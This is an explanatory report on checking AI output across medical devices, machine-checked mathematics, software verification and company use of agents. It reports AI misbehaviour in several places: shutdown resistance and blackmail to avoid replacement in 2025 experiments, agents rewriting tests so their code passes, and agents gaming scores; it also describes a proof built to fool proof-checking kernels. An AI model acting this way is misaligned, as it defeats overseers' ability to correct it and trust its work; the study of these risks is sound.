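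Monitoring also matters because the model inside a device can change. Many device makers will rent a foundation model from another company, which may update it without asking them. The FDA asks how makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model, including its training data and known failures in healthcare, for device makers to cite in their own applications. One file could support many products, but each maker would still have to test its own device. The agency concedes that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

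### Objections and next steps

The public sent the FDA more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to broad claims of "competency" in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants the FDA to test specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to call for help, under a defined intended purpose, and to state where the device is unreliable. This would keep the new rules closer to the present ones and suit a product like UpDoc better than a general assistant, whose maker can't list all its tasks.

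The Chamber also fears that sharp boundaries on the risk grid would lead companies to design products to stay just inside the easier category, because a small change in description could greatly increase the evidence they need. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and argues that the FDA shouldn't presume a product is riskier just because patients use it.

Vaidya reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. If the FDA agreed, makers would have a stronger reason to test before release. A clinician who must answer for a device's errors has to check each output, which takes up much of the time the device was supposed to save.

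The FDA plans to develop a policy, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), but this may take a long time. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, while important guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. UpDoc's clearance could set a precedent in the same way, and other companies may copy its design because the FDA has accepted it once.

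Narrow software may get an easier path to market. On September 16, 2026, the FDA listed a Federal Register notice about exempting radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from premarket notification (the 510(k) step). An exemption would let makers sell these programs without prior review, which would widen the regulatory gap between narrow and general devices.

### High scores and everyday use

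MAI-DxO, a diagnostic AI system from Microsoft, shows how much a system's abilities can exceed its permitted uses. In a study in *Science* in October 2026, the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

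Simulated cases can't show whether that second gap would hold in a real emergency department, where patients forget symptoms and answer questions badly, and test results arrive late. An overall score also gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a missed sprain. If the gap did hold, the AI would reach the right diagnosis in 33 more of every 100 cases. Keeping it out would then do serious harm, which a regulator should count when weighing a delay.

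Despite these scores, Microsoft would have to declare an intended purpose for MAI-DxO and submit evidence for that purpose before selling it as a diagnostic device. Under the approach in the FDA's discussion paper, the study would serve mainly as benchmarking, and Microsoft would still need some confirmation in the clinic.

People ask general chatbots about health without waiting for device approval. ChatGPT has no such approval, but when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. Within the year, OpenAI raised that figure to more than 300 million.

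The discussion paper doesn't resolve this. Covington notes that the FDA leaves open which uses of generative AI in healthcare count as devices, and that the agency acknowledges some or all current uses may fall outside the focus of its oversight. The FDA's view that "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive applies only to software that counts as a device. A company that keeps its assistant outside that category can therefore give the same advice about chest pain without submitting any evidence to the FDA.

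## Mathematics and verified software: general systems whose output is cheap to check

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers produced by an unreleased AI model. Nobody could have tested the model on these problems beforehand, because nobody knew the answers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems attempted, a success rate of about 9%. That rate would keep a medical device out of hospitals, but in mathematics a failed attempt wastes only computing time, as long as someone can recognize that it failed.

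The failed attempts were affordable, too. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, including the failures would raise this to about $1,100 to $11,000. The paper also reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the reasoning.

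### How a proof checker works

A Lean file contains both a statement and its proof. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* gives an example that fits on one line:

```
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide
```

In Lean, "by decide" proves the statement "2 + 2 = 4" by calculation. Lean builds a full proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, the calculation gives "false" and Lean reports an error.

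A proof can cover infinitely many cases, which calculation can't. Lean's creator, de Moura, uses the example of a short program that reverses a list. The theorem is that joining two lists and reversing the result gives the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. This is plainly true if the first list is empty. If it is true for some first list, it stays true when an item is added to the front of that list, because both methods move that item to the end. Lean's kernel checks these two steps, which together cover lists of every length.

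The kernel receives only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or an AI wrote it, or how many wrong attempts came first. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. An author can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean's reference manual warns can prove anything. However, a standard command exposes the gap by listing every assumption behind a theorem.

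The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs and that the false proof was built to pass both. Independent checkers protect well against accidents, because unrelated bugs rarely affect the same proof by chance, but they are less effective against an AI that searches for a way past them.

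Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later there were several such cases, because an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more bugs in Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, caught them all. Lean's developers had a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after it was reported. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to.

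Checking a very long proof by computer is far less work than reading it, but it still takes powerful hardware. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at it. His own machine ran out of memory, and he could check the proof only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores.

### The Unique Games proof

One of OpenAI's October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. The conjecture concerns networks whose points must each get one of a fixed set of colours. Every link has a rule that pairs the colours off, so the colour at either end fixes the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, a computer can find it quickly by trying each colour at one point and following the links. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard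 to distinguish networks where some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from networks where no colouring obeys more than a small fraction of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution.

The proof came with a Lean certificate, which shows that the formal statement is true, but people still had to judge whether that statement was the conjecture. A small error in the statement could have turned it into a different problem. For example, if the colour at one end of each link determined the colour at the other, but not the reverse, the statement would describe a problem that computer scientists had shown to be hard in the 1990s, and the proof would be valid but not new. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the collection matched the original problems.

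The proof was also hard to learn from. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and she found many of its citations irrelevant or confusing. She could tell that it introduced a new kind of code, built by a strange recursive construction, but she still suspected that a more natural proof exists. Mathematicians can rely on the checker to know that the conjecture is true, but they have to work through the paper to use the idea elsewhere.

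A certificate also does not settle who deserves credit. OpenAI listed itself as the author and named no people. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three researchers heard rumours of the AI proof in September and hurried to publish a milestone result of their own.

### The Yang–Mills proof and its outside committee

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had long used it in calculations without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four-dimensional spacetime. In October 2026, OpenAI's models produced a proof for the "pure" theory, which has no matter particles. Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, then reviewed it. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had written the official description of the problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Edward Witten.

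On November 25 the committee reported that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

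Such a theorem would be too weak if it established only that some four-dimensional theory satisfies a standard set of axioms for quantum field theories. In March, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) had already proved in Lean, in *Formalization of QFT*, that a free field satisfies those axioms. A free field is much simpler than Yang–Mills theory because its particles never interact.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction depends on. It plans meetings to help physicists understand the results.

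Even with a perfect proof checker, people can need weeks to confirm what a general system's output means. On November 3, Douglas and colleagues were still checking that the definitions matched those standard in physics and mathematics, and they withheld the proof while they did so. Critics objected to the secrecy. The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, but it decided that the physics community should set any such policy. On November 25, it released OpenAI's remaining material, marked as unassessed.

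### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Reading the statement usually takes much less work than reading the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that an expert can see is wrong. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3, but *a*, *b* and *c* are allowed to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it because it is false. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because an AI can prove it.

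Some statements are long, though. Another company, Axiom, used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement imports 250,000 lines of Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate definitions. He also found that for about 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

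AI can help with this reading. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) used one model to translate Lean statements back into plain English and another to compare the result with the original conjecture. This can catch a missing condition, but it relies on the kind of unreliable judgment that the kernel was supposed to replace.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a broader objection in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any computational problem. They also show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to its written proof. This matters a lot to someone who wants to understand or trust the written argument, but less to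 someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. For that purpose, any proof the kernel accepts is enough if experts have confirmed the formal statement, and confirming one statement doesn't require translating every possible text.

### Proving that a program is correct

Software developers can use the same method. They write a specification of what a program must do, then prove that the program meets it for every permitted input. A precondition describes the permitted inputs, and a postcondition describes what must be true of the result.

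Suppose a program raises a patient's insulin dose, up to a maximum of 60 units:

- **Pre-condition:** the old dose is between 0 and 60.
- **Program:** if the old dose is 58 or less, add 2; otherwise, return 60.
- **Post-condition:** the new dose is no lower than the old one and no higher than 60.

A verifier considers the two branches. In the first, the old dose is at most 58, so adding 2 raises it to at most 60. In the second, the new dose is 60, which can't be lower than the old dose because of the pre-condition. This proves, without running the program, that it meets its specification for every dose.

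Real programs need much longer proofs, which experts used to write by hand. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write them instead. Its 849 tasks came from eight systems that people had already proved correct, including an operating system and a memory allocator, all written in the programming language Rust. The tasks kept the code and specifications but left out the proofs. The models could run the verifier as often as they liked, and a separate program made sure the models didn't alter the task.

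| Model and task | Proved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 3.3 minutes | $0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 3.7 minutes | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 7.2 minutes | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 15.3 minutes | $13.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no helper lemmas (460 tasks) | 87% | 30.8 minutes | $52 |

Opus 4.5 proved 92% of the same 460 tasks when it had helper lemmas, which are intermediate results that human experts had stated to break a long proof into pieces. Without them, it proved only 41% on the hardest project, at $96 per attempt, or about $234 per successful proof. Yang and colleagues doubt that many developers would spend tens or hundreds of dollars on one function every time they edit it.

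Easy checking makes the system itself more capable. Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct proof on its first attempt in only 3% of tasks, but reached 81% by running the verifier, reading the errors and trying again.

These models are at least a year old, and AI has since helped to verify whole programs. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the new code correct. After the Collatz episode, Claude, heavily supervised by Breitner, wrote a new Lean kernel, con-leche, and proved that it can't accept a contradiction. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that con-leche checks Lean's main mathematical library, 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent and doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche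 into a working program. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to produce a second version in Rust, which relies on a different compiler.

### When the specification is wrong

A program that always returns 60 units would also meet the insulin program's sensible-looking specification. It would give a patient on 10 units six times their usual dose, despite a proof that the software is correct. The developer can add that the dose may rise by at most 2 units, but the specification still doesn't mention blood sugar. A program could therefore meet it and raise the dose of someone whose blood sugar is already dangerously low.

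The pre-condition leaves another gap. If an unverified hospital system sends an old dose of 75 units, the program returns 60 and cuts the dose without warning. The proof is still valid because it does not cover old doses above 60.

Someone has to find such omissions by reading the specification and comparing it with what patients and doctors need. The VeruSAGE-Bench tasks average 498 lines of specification and 402 lines of program code and other text. Many tasks in a project share definitions, so a reviewer doesn't have to start again each time, but reading the specification can take as much work as reading the program. Yang and colleagues point out that a verifier can't check whether a specification matches what the user intended. Human experts wrote all the specifications in the benchmark, so the results don't show whether AI can write good ones.

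### Tasks without a specification

For most everyday requests, nobody can write a specification that a computer could check the output against. A manager who asks for a meeting summary wants the important points, but which points are important depends on who will read it and why. The same is true of choosing a job applicant, writing to an angry customer or telling a patient whether chest pain can wait until morning. Most company software has no formal specification either, so people review the code.

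A program can still check parts of such tasks, such as whether a travel booking has the right dates and stays within budget, or whether every figure in a summary appears in the original document. It can't confirm that the traveller will like the hotel or that the summary includes the most important figure.

Science beyond mathematics has the same problem. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that AI has made plausible papers easy to write without making them much easier to check. A reviewer has to find the claims, trace the evidence for each and work out what the author left unstated, and every later reader who wants to verify the paper must repeat this work. Ma proposes that authors record these connections explicitly, so that others can check one short argument at a time. This would make checking easier, but a kernel still could not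 verify that the paper is correct. In October 2025 the main preprint site for computer science began requiring survey articles to pass peer review before posting, because AI had made them so easy to produce.

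## Agents in companies: when checking the work costs more than producing it

Most office work can't be checked automatically the way a proof can, so a person has to judge whether the result is good enough. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini of MIT, Xiang Hui of Washington University and Jane Wu of UCLA build a theory of the economy around the cost of that judgement. They expect companies to use AI agents for a growing amount of work that is too expensive to check. Evidence from software teams supports their claim that checking becomes the bottleneck more strongly than their claim that companies skip it.

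### Two costs and four kinds of work

The model ranks all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. The cost of having an AI do task *i* is

*A* = *i* / *K*

where *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. A company gives the task to AI when *A* is below the wage *w*. The share of tasks that AI does more cheaply than people is therefore *w* × *K*, up to 100%, and doubling *K* doubles that share until it reaches the limit.

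The cost of checking the result is

*V* = *w* × *t* / *S*

where *t* is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. A programmer may learn of a coding error within milliseconds, while an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn whether the decision was sound. The whole wait counts as a cost, even if the review itself takes an hour, because the reviewer remains responsible for the outcome until then.

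A company checks the work only if *V* is below its checking budget, *B*, which means *t* has to be shorter than *B* × *S* / *w*. Computing power doesn't appear in that limit, so in the model better AI increases what agents can do but not what people can check.

Hiring better reviewers may not lower the cost of checking. If a reviewer with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much.

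The two costs divide work into four zones (the examples are only illustrations):

| | People can afford to check the result | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI costs less than a worker** | Safe industrial zone: a short program with good tests | Runaway risk zone: a ten-year business plan |
| **AI costs more than a worker** | Human artisan zone: mending a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: preparing someone to lead a company |

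Catalini, Hui and Wu define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This gap can understate the risk. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, AI can do 60 cheaply, people can afford to check 50, and 35 meet both conditions. The gap is 10 percentage points, but 25 tasks are in the "runaway risk zone", where AI can do the work cheaply but people can't afford to check it. People can also afford to check 15 other tasks, but this doesn't reduce the risk because AI isn't doing them.

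### Why chat, images and short code came first

The first widely used AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code. According to Catalini, Hui and Wu, they succeeded because people could check the output in seconds, at almost no cost compared with its value. A customer who wants a picture of a lighthouse can see at once whether the result is good enough, without having to specify the ideal picture in advance or understand how the model made it.

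This explains how a general system could reach the market before anyone had tested it on most requests. Users checked each result themselves and threw away what they didn't like.

The explanation works better for images than for chat. A person can read an answer about a medicine in seconds but can't tell that quickly whether it is correct. Users often check only that it sounds sensible. Some chat products may therefore have spread because mistakes were hard to notice or cost the developer little, which would put them in the runaway risk zone from the start.

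### Why costly checking might not cause delay

If checking an agent's work costs too much, a company could wait to use the agent. Whether it does depends on how much of the harm from errors it has to pay for, as with testing before release. Suppose an agent saves a company $30 per task compared with an employee, but makes a serious error in 2% of tasks. Each error does $3,000 of harm, which averages $60 per task. Suppose also that a reviewer can catch every error before it does harm.

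| Cost of a check | Share of harm the company pays | Profit per task, unchecked | Profit per task, checked | Best choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | All | –$30 | $10 | Use the agent and check |
| $20 | A quarter | $15 | $10 | Use the agent without checking |
| $40 | All | –$30 | –$10 | Don't use the agent |
| $40 | A quarter | $15 | –$10 | Use the agent without checking |

A company that pays for all the harm doesn't deploy the agent once checks become too expensive. A company that pays for a quarter of the harm uses the agent unchecked at either price of checking, although each task then does $30 more harm than good. The forecast that companies will deploy agents unverified therefore depends on weak liability as well as expensive checks. Catalini, Hui and Wu accept this, and expect companies to keep hiring expert reviewers in medicine, finance and defence, where failures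 are expensive for whoever deploys the system.

Competition strengthens the incentive to skip checks. If customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, a company that spends $20 on each check loses business to one that doesn't. A company that develops ways to check agents also pays the full cost, while its rivals share the benefit. In an interview with Murray in *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini said calls to limit AI to assisting people are unlikely to succeed under this pressure.

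The theory also predicts that checking gets harder over time, because people learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, and AI takes over that work first. In the simplest version of the model, if AI halves the time people spend on such work and nothing replaces it as training, the stock of experience eventually halves, and each check costs twice as much at the same wage. One study that Catalini, Hui and Wu cite found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. That fits the prediction, but the loss of skilled reviewers would show up only years later.

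### When one AI checks another

Companies could use AI to check the work of other AI, and checking would then cost only as much as the computing it requires. Catalini, Hui and Wu distrust this approach because the two systems may share blind spots.

Suppose an agent makes errors in 10% of tasks and a second AI catches 80% of errors. If the second AI is equally good at catching every kind of error, 2% of tasks still contain an error after the check. Now suppose half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share. The second AI misses all of those and catches 80% of the rest, so 6% of tasks still contain an error, three times what the company expects. In the model, these shared errors make a company's measured performance look stable while the true quality of the work falls.

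A small experiment gives some support. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) had AI tools do six kinds of financial paperwork, such as extracting terms from a fund's documents and reconciling accounts. Having the tool reread its output against the source and correct it took 2.3 times as long as the plain version, and Ahuja detected no gain in accuracy. But the tool was checking its own work, and a model is most likely to miss errors that it made itself. A model from another company might do better, and so might an ordinary program that adds up the same figures.

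### Objections to the theory

The model is not calibrated. It takes the wage, the budget for checking and the growth of computing power as given, and it doesn't estimate how much work is in each zone today. It can show how unverified work might grow, but not how much there is or when it would become dangerous. The paper also only sketches its argument that markets underprice checking, and leaves the full mathematics for a later version.

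The model's threshold for checking is also too sharp, because a company can either afford to check a task or it can't. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* instead lets a worker choose how deeply to check. With one of its example cost curves, a check of half the maximum depth costs about 42% as much as a full one. A company can also check a random sample. By the failure-free rule, a sample of 2,995 invoices with no errors is enough to show an average error rate below 1 in 1,000, however many invoices the agent handles. Sampling won't catch every bad invoice, but it keeps the cost of checking from growing with the volume of work. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect companies to sample, but they see it as a sign that checking has fallen behind.

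Better tools can also reduce the work of human reviewers without replacing them. In Ahuja's experiment, when a tool gave no sign of its confidence, reviewers had to check all its output because they had no way to choose what to skip. When the tool had to cite a source and state its confidence for each item, they could check only the 49% of items with the lowest confidence. After this review, at most 1% of items were wrong in 17 of 20 set-ups.

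In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) offers a rival theory in which prices restrain agents. An agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and raising a score its owner doesn't care about, for example by passing a test without solving the real problem. When agents divert more capacity to the score, companies have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Because the agent also gives some weight to profit, it has a reason to divert less.

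This restraint can fail because, in the model, diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. That risk lowers the expected reward for useful work but not for the score, so agents may divert even more. The economy can then settle into a state with either little diversion or a lot. Pinter also finds that spending more on verification doesn't always make people better off. If every company checks more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels some of the benefit. Moving some money from AI capacity to checking can still help.

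Pinter's result depends on agents that care about the company's profit, and customers can't tell from prices whether a particular report is right. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values rather than fitting the theory to company data, and their central estimates gave an economy with fairly little diversion. The theory is still a useful warning against assuming that misbehaviour must grow just because AI does more work.

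According to Murray, Catalini co-created the cryptocurrency project Diem and co-founded a company called Lightspark. This background is relevant because *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends cryptographic records as a way to make AI work easier to trust. Such records can show which model produced a document and who approved it, but not whether the document is correct.

Besides waiting or skipping the check, a company can split the job. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that companies will do this when the result is costly to check or when they can't pass responsibility to someone else. In an audit, for example, a company might let a general agent extract figures from documents but keep control of the evidence, the review and the final signature. If they are right, general agents will enter such companies early but with narrow duties. This too is a theory, which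 they illustrate with cases but don't test on data.

### Software teams write more code but finish little more work

The strongest evidence on whether checking the work limits companies comes from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). They studied 718 companies that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks software teams' work. Their data cover about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, completed tasks and meetings.

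Companies adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes at early adopters with changes at companies that adopted later or not at all. This comparison measures the effect of AI only if the companies would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton consider this assumption reasonable because approval and purchasing take much longer in some companies than in others, for reasons that have little to do with growth.

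| Measure | Change after adopting coding assistants | Change after adopting coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% | 30% |
| Saved changes to the code | 9% | 20% |
| Batches of code sent for review | 5% | 23% |

All the increases for agents are statistically significant. For assistants, which mainly suggest code as a person types, only the increase in saved changes is significant. Neither tool led to a significant increase in completed tasks or projects. For agents, the data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%.

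Much of the extra work got stuck in review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the code for changes. For example, if reviewers can handle 100 batches a week and developers start sending 123, after ten weeks 230 batches will be waiting, which is more than two weeks of review work.

This supports Catalini, Hui and Wu's claim that review is the bottleneck, but goes against their forecast that companies will release work without it. If these companies had released the extra code unreviewed, completed work should have risen roughly in line with the code. Instead, much of the code waited for review or went back to the developer. This delay came after the companies had bought the agents, so a count of companies that use agents would not show it.

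The result has limits. Some companies may have loosened their reviews even though the average company did not. Companies that pay for a service to track their engineers may be more careful than others. The data also end in March 2026, before the release of the latest coding agents, which may write code that needs fewer corrections.

Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. For agents, they ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in a company's total workforce. Their estimate for engineers is less precise, and they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

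### A good demonstration and a dependable tool

A demonstration is a poor guide to whether a tool is worth using in a company. Ahuja ran the six kinds of paperwork on four AI models, each in three versions, making 72 set-ups. Of these, 57 got one case entirely right, which is roughly what managers see in a demonstration. Only 32 met a standard for regular use, which required 99% accuracy, the same answer each time, citations that appeared in the document, and confidence ratings that separated right answers from wrong ones.

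All the models extracted fixed fields without error, but they averaged only 80% when they reconciled accounts. One model scored 93% over all the tasks but 32% on reconciliation, a weakness that a buyer who knew only the overall score would have no reason to expect. Its answers on whether a discrepancy existed were about as accurate as guessing, and it gave the correct amount far less often.

Ahuja worked alone, and the standard for regular use reflects one practitioner's opinion. Most of the documents were artificial and cleaner than real ones, so the tools would probably do worse in an office. The checking itself also went wrong when one answer key contained a mistake. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake. Ahuja noticed the error only because the result seemed implausible.

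### What companies tell surveys

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked its readers and panel members whether they let AI agents change live systems without a person's approval. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 56% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents already allowed certain changes "based on automated evaluation results alone" or were building systems to allow this within a year. The figure had been 75% a month earlier, in July.

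The 56% is made up of the 32% that already allowed such changes in August, though only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and the 24% that were working towards it. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. This fits Hydari and Muzaffar's idea that companies give general agents narrow duties.

The August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom worked for organisations without autonomous agents. That leaves about 118 people, so even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. This sample wasn't random, and VentureBeat surveyed different people each month. More of the August respondents made final decisions on AI purchases, but the figure also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. Companies rarely change their rules this much in a month, so some of the fall probably reflects who answered. The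 survey doesn't show why other companies became more cautious.

They may have had good reason. Of the respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that at least one system had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. Passing an internal test, then, often isn't enough. But the 61% isn't a failure rate for individual systems, because a company with 100 systems has many more chances of a failure than a company with one.

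Companies also have to repeat much of the work when they change models. In October VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees, and 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year but kept the rest of the application. Of this group, 70% needed "a few weeks or more" of engineering work beyond the change itself, and 36% needed more than a month (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). For 45%, the new model did worse, so the company reworked the application or went back to the old model.

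These weeks are a trust cost that recurs with each new model. If a better model appears every four months and each swap takes a month, a company that always switches to the latest model spends a quarter of its time on swaps. A manager at Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, told Marshall that in a live system he would probably keep the existing model. Upwork uses both narrow and general systems, giving repeated, well-defined work to small models tuned for it and open-ended work to larger ones.

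### Whether AI makes programmers faster

People who use AI can misjudge how much it helps them. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

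That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain was larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

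METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), no longer asked anyone to work without AI. It gave participants one of two Anthropic models and eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone used AI, the pilot can't show how much either model speeds people up compared with working alone. The task is also very easy to check, since anyone can run the program and time it, whereas Chen and Stratton's companies had to find out whether new code would cause trouble in a large product.

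### Who reads the code at Anthropic

Anthropic's leaders have said that Claude writes most of the code in many of the company's teams, but this doesn't show how closely anyone checked that code.

When agents write much more code than people did, reviewers can't keep reading it in the same way. If a team's output rises tenfold, an engineer who used to review 100 lines a day would have to read 1,000 to check the same share. The team would have to rely more on automated tests, other AI systems or selective reading, or accept that people read some code only superficially.

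An outside assessment by METR suggests that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR studied that research for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

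This is a much better result than Chen and Stratton's companies got. Anthropic has newer models, and a laboratory can measure a model's progress with tests that have clear answers, while a business has to learn whether customers can rely on its product. Outsiders can't easily examine the difference. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

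### Why a developer's reputation isn't enough

A company that can't check all of an agent's work might choose a developer it trusts, but good behaviour in one test is a poor guide to behaviour in another, as two 2025 experiments cited by Catalini, Hui and Wu show. In one, researchers gave models mathematics problems and told them to allow a shutdown. Grok 4 resisted in about 72% to 97% of tests, while Claude 4 models almost never did. In the other, Anthropic placed models in a simulated company, where emails revealed that they were going to be replaced and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% to 96% of runs.

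These models are now old, and Anthropic set up its scenario so that blackmail was the only way left to avoid replacement. The rates therefore don't show how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary work.

Even a low rate of cheating matters when nobody checks the work. If an agent cheated in 1% of runs, it would have about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. Cheating also makes work harder to check. An honest mistake may look wrong at a glance, but when an agent rewrites a test so that its code passes, the result looks right. The reviewer then also has to examine how the agent did the work.

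### What insurers cover

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect successful AI companies to sell guaranteed results instead of software. A customer would pay for correctly processed claims, for example, and the seller would cover the cost of errors. To price that guarantee, the seller must know how often its agents fail, so checking would become part of what it sells.

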